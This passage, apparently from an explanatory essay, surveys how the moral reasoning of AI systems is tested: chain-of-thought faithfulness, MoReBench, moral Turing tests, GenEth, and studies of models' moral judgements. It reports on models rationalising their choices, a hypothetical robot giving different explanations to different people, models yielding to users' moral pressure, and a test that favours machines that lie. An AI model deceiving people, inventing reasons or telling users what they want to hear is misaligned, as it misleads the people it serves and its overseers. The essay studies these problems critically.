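A model working through a long calculation may have to write down the intermediate steps, so its text is likely to contain much of the information it used. Von Arx and Deng of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggested in 2025 that chains of thought may be highly informative despite being unfaithful. But a model can make an ethical choice, such as one between a doctor and five criminals, without working anything out in writing, so we have less reason to trust its explanation of that choice.

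The percentages also depend on who or what decides whether a model has admitted using a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines this problem. One classifier might count any mention of the hint as an admission, while another might count only a statement that the hint changed the answer, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

Kasat and colleagues looked for unfaithful moral reasoning without using hints. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and collected more than 600 responses. Other models classified the reasoning using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The first two stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle two concern social expectations and rules, and the last two concern abstract principles. The last two stages accounted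 for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% of typical human responses.

Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues associated with lower stages. The researchers call this "moral decoupling" and consider it a sign that the models have learned to sound morally mature without reasoning that way. The mismatch was largest in mid-sized models, such as Llama 4 Scout, and smallest in large models trained to reason.

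This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the hint experiments. Kohlberg's stages describe people's reasons, and two people at the same stage can make opposite choices. One may steal the drug out of loyalty to his wife, and another may refuse because his neighbours would disapprove. Somebody therefore has to decide which stage a choice belongs to. Kasat and colleagues accept that part of their argument may be circular, because developers train models to give the kind of answer that Kohlberg's highest stages describe.

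### Grading the reasoning

Other researchers grade how good the reasoning is, whether or not it produced the answer. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,000 moral scenarios and recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy. For each scenario, the experts listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and weighted each from −3 to +3, for a total of 23,018 criteria. A language model then checks whether a response meets each criterion.

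In one scenario, students use an AI chess tutor that may weaken their independent thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not connect this with how the students would perform in upcoming tournaments, but GPT-5-mini did. A benchmark that graded only the final recommendation could have missed this difference.

On average, the models' chains of thought met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for the second figure, but its results for individual models average 47.9%.) High scores in mathematics and coding did not predict high scores in moral reasoning.

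Zhu and Lazar argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that these results underestimate the models. The experts had listed considerations, while the models had written ordinary answers, which can be good without mentioning everything relevant. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to list criteria too, the lists covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' ordinary answers.

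They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After they used models to rewrite these criteria more generally, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Zhu and Lazar make a strong case that the original scores depended partly on the wording. However, more general criteria are also easier to meet. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the much more capable GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the revised test barely distinguishes them. Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them. A list by the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B covered 86% of the experts' points, but its ordinary answers scored only 54%.

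Neither study establishes why a model made its choice. Zhu and Lazar say their results do not settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons. For some models, Chiu and colleagues could grade only a summary of the chain of thought. They also found only a weak relationship between the quality of a model's reasoning and the quality of its final response. On the main measure, the correlation was 0.21 and was not statistically significant.

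### Good reasons for opposite choices

A benchmark of this kind should not favour one side of a real dilemma. To check this, Chiu and colleagues asked two groups of experts to argue for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two groups' arguments received almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55.

This is intended in the benchmark, but it reveals a weakness in relying on justifications. If experts can defend both choices equally well, so could a machine. It could report one patient's refusal because her health matters and keep another's secret because her autonomy matters, giving a good justification each time, even if the only difference between the patients was that the second was rich.

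A bad justification can also be persuasive. Suppose a robot leaves a patient in pain and explains at length that it respected her right to refuse treatment. The explanation might impress her family, but it would not justify the decision if she was too confused to understand the choice. Kasat and colleagues found that models use the language of rights and dignity in nearly every dilemma. If so, that language is weak evidence that a model noticed facts like the patient's confusion. High ratings from readers would not settle the question, since readers may be responding to the style.

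Models may also adapt their reasons to their audience. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) is about models that go along with a user's moral judgement whether the user is right or wrong. Some adaptation is harmless, as when a robot tells a doctor about a medical risk and tells the patient, in simpler words, that she could become ill. But if the robot tells the doctor that it acted because of the risk and the patient that it acted because the hospital required it, at least one explanation is incomplete and may be false.

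The most serious of these problems is rationalisation, which is inventing a respectable reason for a choice made on other grounds. People do it too, and we don't usually conclude that their reasons are worthless, but we can often check those reasons against years of behaviour. A language model may have no such history, and it can produce a polished defence of any choice in seconds.

### Making reasons harder to invent

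One remedy, suggested by the ambulance example, is to test whether the machine acts on its stated reason in other cases. Suppose a model says it kept a patient's refusal private because she was competent. If testers rewrite the case so that she is delirious and change nothing else, the decision should probably change, but it should stay the same if they only make her rude or rich. Testers can run thousands of such comparisons on a model, which they could not do with a doctor.

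Models do not always pass. Zhu and Lazar cite Shaw and colleagues (2026), who found that irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Kasat and colleagues propose a related test that uses dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer conflicts with the correct action.

Consistency is limited evidence that a machine is ethical, because a machine that always ignores disabled patients' wishes is also consistent. Testers must also decide which differences between cases matter, and they may disagree about whether, for instance, a patient's age should affect the decision. Still, testers do not need to agree on the right answer to show that a machine fails by its own standard when it gives a reason and then ignores it in similar cases.

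Another remedy is to give reasons in a form that people can challenge. A patient can find little to dispute in "I acted in your best interests", but if the machine says "I emailed your doctor because you missed the noon tablet and your risk was above the agreed limit", she can answer that she took the tablet, that the risk estimate was wrong, or that nobody had agreed the limit with her. Specific reasons are useful even if the explanation is not faithful, because a false claim about her tablet is easier to expose than a vague appeal to her welfare. However, the patient must be well enough to complain, and someone must have the authority to correct the decision.

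The strongest protection against rationalisation is to produce the justification from the decision process itself, as ETHAN could. Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid in which a rule-based component makes the ethical decision and machine learning supplies facts about the world. In a care robot, a language model could listen to the patient and record whether she had refused her tablet or seemed confused, and what she was worried about. Written rules would then determine whether to call the doctor, and the robot would report the facts and the rule it had used.

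That report would faithfully describe how the robot applied the rule but, as with a verified governor, it would be only as accurate as the model's description of the patient. If she said "not now" and the model recorded a refusal, the robot would correctly give the recorded refusal as its reason for calling the doctor. She would need to see what the model had recorded to correct it.

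## What is an ethical Turing test, and what would passing it show?

A machine can give good reasons for a bad choice, so some researchers use ethical Turing tests, which leave its reasons aside and compare its choices with people's. These tests are based on Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen computer and has to say which is which. Turing proposed asking whether a computer could do well at this game instead of asking whether machines can think.

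### From talking to acting

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a moral Turing test in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). Interrogators talk to a person and a machine about moral questions only. If they cannot identify the machine more often than by guessing, it counts as a moral agent by this standard. This is harder to achieve than the result usually associated with Turing's game, in which an average interrogator has no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*).

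Allen and colleagues wanted a way to avoid disagreements about ethical standards. A utilitarian and a Kantian may never agree on whether a nurse should lie to a frightened patient, but both can judge whether a reply sounds like it came from a person.

However, a conversation mainly tests how well the machine talks, and even a swindler can speak movingly about honesty. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that morality is mainly about what an agent does, rather than how well it converses. The philosopher Aleksei Antipov raises another difficulty in a survey of these tests, *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI* (2025). The question "Are you a machine?" has no moral content, but the answer is either honest or a lie. A machine that answers honestly reveals itself and fails, so the test favours machines that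 lie.

Allen and colleagues recognised that testing conversation alone was not enough and described a second version based on conduct. The judge reads paired descriptions of what a person and a machine actually did, with every clue to their identity removed, and tries to pick out the machine.

They rejected this version too, because a judge could identify the machine by its better behaviour. Suppose the judge compares a nurse's night shifts with a care robot's. The nurse is kind but sometimes snaps at a patient who rings for the fifth time, and once skips the three o'clock check. The robot never does either, so the judge would soon learn to pick it out, and it would fail the test. Something like this may have happened since. Antipov cites an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, who suggest that people recognised a computer's moral answers partly because those answers seemed better than the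 human ones.

In the third version, the comparative moral Turing test, the judge reads the same kind of paired descriptions but says whether one agent acted less morally than the other, rather than which one is the machine. The machine passes unless judges pick it as the less moral one significantly more often than they pick the person, so the patient robot would now pass.

Allen and colleagues thought even this standard might be too low, for two reasons. A machine could sometimes do something clearly wrong and still pass if it did well enough overall. And the people it has to match often behave badly, while we are likely to be less forgiving of a machine that harms someone by calculation.

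The comparative test also depends on whoever writes the descriptions. "The carer left the room when the patient began to cry" sounds callous unless the description adds that the patient had asked to be alone. If the writer has to decide which details matter morally, the writer makes some of the moral judgments before the judge reads the description.

### Learning a principle from ethicists

Allen, Varner and Zinser inspired Anderson and Anderson's Ethical Turing Test, by the Andersons' own account, but in the Andersons' version the tester only counts how often the machine's choices match an ethicist's. Identities are not hidden, so no one has to guess which is the machine.

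They used the test on GenEth, the program that learned a five-part rule about when a car should take control from its driver. The program's first two cases help show what they were testing.

In each case, the program subtracts the ethicist's scores for the worse action from those for the better one. Δ is the difference between an action's score and the alternative's. The program starts with a principle so loose that it rates all actions equally, then raises the minimum values of Δ until the principle gives the ethicist's verdict in every case.

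In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into another lane that is clear. The ethicist says that the car should leave the driver alone. The two actions differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy, where leaving the driver alone scores 2 points higher. The program concludes that an action is preferable if:

Δautonomy ≥ −1

The second case is the drifting driver described earlier, where the better action, taking control, scores 2 points higher on staying in lane and 2 points lower on autonomy. The program's first rule gets this wrong, because −2 is below the minimum of −1. It therefore adds a second way for an action to qualify:

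Δlane ≥ 1, or (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

Taking control of the drifting car now qualifies under the first part. In the earlier case, leaving the driver alone qualifies under the second part and taking control qualifies under neither. Both verdicts match the ethicist's, and four more cases produced the full rule.

The rule can then be applied to situations outside its training. One of the test questions says only that the driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit. Taking control would again cost 2 points of autonomy. One part of the full rule prefers an action if it scores at least 1 point higher on keeping to the limit and no more than 1 point lower on preventing harm. The answer therefore depends on how many points mild speeding is worth:

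| Advantage of taking control on the speed score | What the rule prefers |
|---|---|
| 2 points | Taking control |
| 1 point | Neither, since both actions qualify |
| 0 points | Leaving the driver alone |

If a scorer gave mild speeding the same values that the ethicist gave speeding in a training case in which the driver is taking a passenger to hospital, the first row would apply. The car would then take over from anyone driving slightly above the limit without an emergency. Many drivers would object, and they could reasonably blame either the rule or the scores. The human ethicists who took the test read the question in English, but the machine's answer depended on numerical scores. The test therefore checks the rule and the scoring together, but not whether a car could work out the scores from its cameras.

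### What 88% agreement means

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: reminding patients about medication, deciding whether to press a patient who has refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists each answered all 28, giving 140 answers. (The paper's wording could suggest 28 questions in each domain, but that would have produced 560 answers.) The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 answers, or about 88%.

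One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21. Without the project's ethicist, the agreement rate is 95 out of 112, or about 85%.

About 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, so its rule was bound to give the project ethicist's answers to them. Agreement on these questions shows that other ethicists share that person's verdicts, but not that the rule works on new cases. Only 11 questions were new, and they produced 55 answers. Given the overall rate of 88%, agreement on those 55 could be anywhere from 69% to 100%. With two options per question, a program that guessed would agree about half the time.

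All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on each of the other 11. The most contested domain was whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Anderson and Anderson think people are least likely to use an autonomous system in this domain because it is so ethically sensitive. They say a machine passes if "a significant number" of its answers match the ethicists', but they don't specify how many. They point out that counting matches can also show whether a later version has improved.

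They expected to raise the score just by rewording the questions "to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". This might remove real misunderstandings, but it would also make the test easier, because ethicists would be more likely to weigh the same features as the program if the wording pointed to them. Some of the original disagreements may have arisen because an ethicist noticed something that the program's features left out. If so, rewording the question to exclude that consideration would raise the score while hiding the program's omission.

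### An exam for any design

Despite these limits, the test has an advantage over the proofs about ETHAN and the smart home because it needs only the machine's answers. The same 28 questions would work for a planner with written rules, a program that learned its rules from an ethicist, or a language model whose rules nobody has written down. A regulator could ask them without seeing the code, which would suit manufacturers who regard it as a trade secret.

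The test can also reveal mistakes that a proof does not. Five ethicists asked about the fire in the smart home would all have disagreed with the home's decision not to evacuate.

An ethical Turing test does not show why a machine gave a wrong answer. If a care robot and an ethicist disagree about whether to call a doctor, the fault could be in the robot's rule, its estimate of the patient's risk, its ranking of her wishes, or the ethicist's judgment. An engineer has to look inside the robot to find out.

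### The objection to imitation

Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that the whole approach is a poor way to evaluate an autonomous system. They think it relies on imitation even when the judge compares actions instead of conversation, and that this leads to three faults.

The first is deception. To seem moral, a machine only has to give the answers a judge expects, and its makers can design it to do that. Imitating human conversation is also no longer much of an obstacle. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status* reports that researchers announced in March 2025 that a language model had passed Turing's original test. A machine that can pass for a person in general conversation can presumably also do so when the subject is ethics, regardless of how it would act in a hospital.

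The second problem is that a machine can pass the test despite poor reasoning. The robot that emails the doctor after four hours would match a good nurse in every test case where four hours happened to be the right delay, but it would fail a patient who needed help after two hours.

Third, a machine can pass even if it does worse than it could. A care robot may be able to monitor the breathing of every patient on a ward all night, while a nurse can check each one only once an hour. If the robot ignored all but one reading an hour for each patient, a judge would find it no less moral than the nurse, even though it would be letting patients come to harm that it could easily prevent.

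These objections do not apply equally to every version. The Andersons' test has no judge to fool, and it compares the machine's answers with what ethicists think people should do, which is usually better than what people do. It is still open to a form of cheating, since a program could memorise the answers. The objection about reasoning also applies. Anyone can read GenEth's rule and see whether it makes sense, but that involves inspecting the program, and the test result adds nothing to that inspection.

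Arnold and Scheutz would replace the test with verification, a term they use for more than mathematical proof. They want designers to make the machine's decision process transparent, explicitly represent the norms it follows, and be able to show that this process reliably leads to the right conduct. People could then hold somebody accountable for the design before the machine harms anyone.

For a machine like ETHAN, this is clearly better evidence than a score out of 28. But it is available only if designers build the machine that way. A language model has no explicit list of norms to check, so someone who accepts Arnold and Scheutz's standard has to keep such models away from morally important decisions or do without the evidence. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson took a position close to the first option. He found it hard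 to see how anyone could guarantee ethical behaviour from systems trained on unvetted data, and thought people were unlikely to accept them without a guarantee. Many people have since accepted them. For those systems, a flawed test may be one of the few checks available.

### Can a machine pass without acting morally?

The philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn is more optimistic about the test. *The Moral Turing Test* (Bohn, 2024) defends it as a good behavioural test of whether an artificial intelligence can act morally. Bohn claims that any machine that passes acts morally. A machine that fails may also act morally, since an honest machine might fail by admitting that it is a machine.

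This approach has some merit, because we cannot look inside other people either, and we call someone kind based on what they say and do. Antipov explains that the tester can also point to a machine that acts morally without first defining morality, much as Turing avoided having to define thinking. On Antipov's reading of Bohn, acting morally does require enough autonomy for the machine to choose what it does.

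Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written extensively on Turing, replied in the same journal later in 2024. According to Antipov, she objected that the test is vulnerable to false positives, because a machine might pass thanks to a cunning programmer or a gullible judge. This is a serious problem for Bohn's claim that passing is sufficient, since a single machine that passes without acting morally is a counterexample.

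The disagreement is partly about what kind of test Turing invented. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* distinguishes three readings. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. On the inductive reading, success in the imitation game is evidence that the machine has the relevant features of a thinking brain, or at least can imitate them. On the third reading, which Proudfoot defends, a machine thinks if we react to it in the game as a thinking thing. In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, Proudfoot argues that the other two readings conflict with things Turing wrote in 1948 and 1952 and fail to explain why the game is designed as it is. If Turing had wanted only to measure a computer's abilities, he could have given it a set of problems, with no hidden rival and no need to deceive anyone.

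The third reading would be hard to accept for ethics, even if it works for intelligence, because a robot that charmed a panel of judges while neglecting its patients would be ethical by definition. The behaviourist reading has a similar problem unless the behaviour includes everything the machine does, which no test covers.

This leaves the inductive reading, on which passing is evidence whose strength depends on how often unsound machines pass. Suppose half the care robots submitted to a regulator are sound, and 90% of the sound ones pass. If only 10% of the unsound ones pass, then 90% of the robots that pass are sound. But suppose manufacturers learn what the judges like, and the pass rate for unsound robots rises to 60% with the same test and judges. Then only 60% of the robots that pass are sound, compared with 50% of all those submitted, so the regulator learns very little from a pass.

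Bohn (2025) replied briefly to Proudfoot in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test*. According to Antipov, Bohn argues that the test concerns artificial morality, not the natural morality of human beings. Antipov describes artificial morality as human morality reduced to machine-readable code, with moral rules and principles put into a form that a program can apply. On this view, a machine's lack of feelings or understanding of what it is doing is no objection to the test, since nobody claimed that a machine that passed had natural morality.

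The reply works well against critics who think a moral agent needs an inner life, but it is weaker against the objection that a judge may be gullible. If a robot leaves a patient in pain and the judge fails to notice, the robot has not behaved well by the standards of either kind of morality. Bohn could insist on careful judges and long tests, but then the result would depend largely on how good the judges are and how long the test lasts.

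Antipov concludes that the test can demonstrate that a system is ethically safe but cannot prove that it is a moral agent in the human sense. The claim about safety is more convincing for a narrow device. Antipov gives the example of PARO, a social robot built for a particular purpose, and follows Gerdes and Øhrstrøm in recommending the test for situations that testers can describe in full. A robot like PARO can affect people in only a limited number of ways, so a long list of questions could cover most of them, but nobody could write such a list for a general assistant.

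### Whose judgement should be the standard?

Every version of the test needs somebody to compare the machine with. Allen and colleagues used ordinary people. In *Towards Moral Machines*, Susan Anderson rejects ordinary human conduct as a target: "We are not ideal beings!" She thinks machines should do better than copy us, and would not build all human values into them, because people are prone to behave unethically.

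Ethicists' judgements avoid some of that weakness. A person who would keep a lost wallet may still know they should return it, so a panel asked what ought to happen will usually set a higher standard than a record of what people did. But the Andersons' panel had only five members. Ethicists who trained in similar places may share blind spots, and whoever chooses the panel can influence the result. A hospital that recruited five ethicists strongly committed to patient autonomy would get a different answer key from one that recruited five who put health first.

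The philosopher Jonathan Dancy proposed another standard in a discussion of Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines*. Dancy thinks we want machines that respond to situations as wise and virtuous people would, or at least mimic what such people would do. In his view, the machines need not follow moral principles, because wise people don't work from principles either. What is right in one situation may be wrong in a very slightly different one, and no rule determines when this happens. His example is negligence, which has no general criteria, though people who understand the concept can tell case by case whether somebody was negligent.

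If Dancy is right, it is a mistake to look for a rule like GenEth's, in which a given difference in autonomy always counts the same way. There would also be no complete set of moral rules to verify, so the natural way to assess a machine would be to compare it with good judges. But Dancy's view also weakens that test, because if a small change in a case can reverse the right answer, agreement on 28 cases is poor evidence about the twenty-ninth. Allen's reply to Dancy suggests a middle position, in which principles such as maximising overall well-being may have exceptions but are useful rules of thumb for deciding which features to check in each new case. A tester could use these principles to choose which features to vary from one question to the next.

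Dancy's standard also leaves open who counts as wise, and the choice of judges can change the result. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023) compared ethical advice from humans with advice from a language model. People recruited online preferred the model's advice in 60% of 517 choices, while neither business students nor a group of ethics experts and clergy showed a significant preference.

Holding machines and people to the same standard may also be a mistake. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, gave people a dilemma in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save four. People blamed a human more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing. This difference did not appear when the robot looked humanlike.

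This is a problem for the comparative test, which removes all clues to who did what. A judge might approve of an agent's doing nothing, then blame the agent after learning that it was a robot. Hiding the agent's identity protects the machine from prejudice, but it also hides a fact that people seem to think is morally relevant. Testers could run the comparison once with the identity hidden and once with it revealed. If the verdicts differed, somebody would still have to decide whether the difference was a bias to correct or a reasonable expectation of machines.

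For some questions, the best judges are probably the people the machine will deal with. An ethicist can say whether a competent patient's refusal deserves respect, but the patient knows better how it would feel to have a robot report her, and a doctor knows better than either how dangerous a missed dose would be. A panel of all three would disagree more often than five ethicists did, but its agreement would be stronger evidence that the machine had acted ethically.

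### Can a good average hide an atrocity?

Suppose judges compare a care robot with a nurse in 100 pairs of actions. They rate the robot better in 50, find no difference in 30 and rate it worse in 20. The robot passes the comparative test easily. But it might have been a little brusque in 19 of those 20 cases and ignored a choking patient in the other.

A high rate of agreement can also hide a serious failure. A search-and-rescue robot that matched the ethicists on 99 questions out of 100 would score well above GenEth's 88%, even if on the remaining question it chose to abandon a child because she did not respond when it called.

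The test could instead require that judges never rate the machine worse than the person. This would catch the case of the choking patient, but judges make mistakes and disagree about small things. If they wrongly marked down a faultless robot in 5% of comparisons, its chance of getting through 100 comparisons without a bad mark would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and hardly any nurse would pass either.

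A more sensible test would take account of how bad each action was. Antipov describes an "ethical competence test" by James Moor, whose four kinds of ethical agent appeared earlier. Moor avoids paradoxes and yes-or-no questions, and has the options rated on a scale from less preferable to more ethical. A tester using such a scale could distinguish the brusque reply from the neglected patient. But if the tester averaged the ratings, 50 small courtesies could still make up for the choking.

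A tester could prevent this by comparing the worst violations first, as ETHAN does when it ranks plans. The tester would count the deaths each agent could have prevented, then the injuries, and consider manners only if those counts were equal. The robot would then fail because of the one patient, however polite it had been to everyone else. People would have to agree on the ranking beforehand, and the nurse's clean record over 100 actions might still be partly luck.

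A rare failure is also worse in a machine than in a person. When a nurse makes a terrible decision, the damage is usually confined to that nurse's patients. If a manufacturer sells 10,000 robots with the same fault, every one of them may ignore a choking patient in the same circumstances. A test that a robot can pass just by doing about as well as a human colleague does not account for this difference.

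No scoring method can reveal a fatal error if the questions leave out the situation that causes it. For example, the robot might ignore a choking patient only when another patient is calling, and a tester who never thought of that combination would give it full marks.

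## How have language models done on tests of moral judgement?

Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed their moral Turing tests in 2000, but apparently nobody ran them systematically until researchers had language models to test. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran modified versions of two of the tests on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.

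The researchers first asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five acts were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke only social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, the researchers then paired a highly rated student answer with GPT-4's first answer to the same question.

Of the 299 American adults who completed the survey, the researchers analysed responses from the 286 who passed their checks. These raters were not told that a machine had written some of the answers, and only seven guessed. They preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of ten qualities, finding them more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, thinking their author a better person, and agreeing with them more. There was no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4 therefore met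 the standard of the comparative test, which requires only that the machine not seem less moral than the person.

The researchers then told the raters that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. They chose correctly about 71% of the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, which a machine passes only if judges do no better than guessing.

Aharoni and colleagues suspect that raters could identify GPT-4 partly because its answers were better. If so, we would expect raters to identify it more often on the moral offences, where they preferred it more strongly, but they identified it slightly more often on the breaches of convention (73% against 70%). Style may have mattered more than quality. When asked how the answers differed, 70% of raters mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students'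 324, and nobody had told GPT-4 to write like a student.

A machine can evidently fail the original test because of its prose style, which is not a moral fault. Passing the comparative test is also weaker evidence of moral judgement than it seems. Almost everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so the raters were mostly comparing how well each author explained an easy verdict. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the journal that published the experiment, attributes the raters' preference to style.

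### Against a professional ethicist

In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues published a harder test than a comparison with students in an introductory course. They compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but the difference in nuance was not significant.

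The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to this method in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He saw no reason to trust the average verdict of people reading quickly online over that of someone who had thought about the problem at length. This is a fair objection to calling GPT-4o the better ethicist. The ratings are better evidence that people will find its advice convincing, which could be dangerous if the advice is bad.

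GPT-4o may also have seen some of the columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that its training period overlapped with the dates of the dilemmas. They avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4 came out, and they gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style guide. In their pilot, the 2023 comparison described in the last section, ethics experts showed no significant preference, but there were only 11 experts, too few to rule out a sizeable preference in either direction.

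In the main experiment, 642 people each considered five dilemmas:

| What people saw | How often they chose the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful, so part of the rise from 27% to 47% may come from the change of question. The last two groups answered the same question about the same advice, and labelling the sources lowered GPT-4's result by about seven percentage points.

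Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar prejudice. Their participants agreed less with judgements they believed came from a machine, whether or not they were right about the source. But in the most personal dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the machines' answers than with other people's. Participants correctly identified whether a moral or practical judgement came from a person or a machine 64% of the time for one model and 71% for a newer one.

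Both studies appeared in 2026 but used models that were years old. Garcia and colleagues used two versions of GPT-3.5. Newer models would probably do at least as well with raters, but these results do not show that.

A model that pleases raters may still not judge as people do. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment, led by Matthew Grizzard, that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good acts as better. Correlation ignores such differences of scale. If people rate three acts 2, 4 and 6 and a model rates them 1, 4 and 7, the correlation is perfect although only one rating matches.

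### Are the judgements stable?

These experiments mostly treat a model's answer to one version of a question as its judgement. If the answer changes when nothing morally important has changed, a good score may depend on how the tester happened to ask.

People have this weakness too. Psychologists have reported that shoppers are more helpful near pleasant smells, such as that of cinnamon rolls, and that people are less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for similar effects in models. They collected 60 distractors, half short texts and half images, which were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but had no bearing on the moral question. A text might describe a picnic or a foul smell, for example. They added the texts to questions from three existing tests and measured how the probability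 of each answer changed in GPT-4.1 and three small models.

When a question had a clearly better answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B 30 percentage points less likely on average to choose the better action. Most of that drop came from adding any text at all, because unpleasant texts lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did. Emotion mattered much more in a test that asked models to judge other people's everyday behaviour. Unpleasant texts made Gemma 3 4B 48 points more likely to call an act wrong than it was with no text, and 53 points more likely than it was with neutral text.

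Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. However, the effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, the most capable of the four, so the largest figures are a poor guide to leading models. A change in probability also does not always change the answer, because a model whose probability of helping the victim falls from 95% to 65% will still usually help.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested models on real disputes and found that larger models handled trivial changes well, but not other changes. The test used 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole?, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B had to decide who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. The researchers then changed either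 the post, while keeping the conflict the same, or the way they asked for a verdict.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (three runs did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| A trivial edit, such as different weather | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from a neutral point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate opening message | 22.5% |
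| Giving the post with no instructions | 55.0% |

Trivial edits to a story changed the models' verdicts no more than asking again did. Retelling the story changed about a quarter of the verdicts, although it should not change who was at fault. The retellings also dropped the forum's own vocabulary, which may explain some of the changes.

Some changes in a model's verdict are defensible. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. The researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. A person might also think worse of someone so sure of himself. Changing a verdict because the same instructions appear in a different message is much harder to defend.

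The last row is less reliable because the models, given no instructions, replied with free-form advice, and another model had to work out whom they blamed. Two people who classified a sample of these replies agreed on only 66% of them, so some of the 55% is probably misclassification. Even so, the models blamed the narrator in 38% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, and in only 9% when they had no instructions. If a company tests a model with one set of instructions and sells it with another, the model may therefore behave quite differently for customers than it did in the test.

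Pressure from other people is harder to assess, because a good judge should sometimes give way to it. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* reports an experiment on nine models that applied pressure in both directions. Each question had two options, and the researchers added a note claiming that experts, or most people, favoured one of them. Nobody argued with the model, so this was milder than a user who keeps objecting. With the most strongly worded notes, the average results were:

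| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral questions | 36.8% | 37.1% |

The researchers conclude that models are selective about which advice they follow on factual questions but not on moral ones. Asking the models to reason first raised the rates at which they followed good and bad moral advice to about 51% each. Telling them to judge independently lowered both rates to about 17%, so they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice.

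This conclusion depends on what counts as a right answer. Before any pressure, the models matched the test's answers to the moral questions only 50.3% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. A model whose answers are unrelated to the official ones has no basis for treating a note that favours the official answer differently from one that opposes it, so it should follow both about equally often. Even GPT-4o scored only 48.6%, so the questions may be flawed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models cannot distinguish good moral advice from bad. It does show that an unsupported note can change many models' moral answers, though by very different amounts. GPT-4o abandoned 13% of its right answers, and the smaller GPT-4o mini abandoned 68%.

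All three experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current models. Testers can use the same methods on any model that answers questions.

### What tests can show about untested cases

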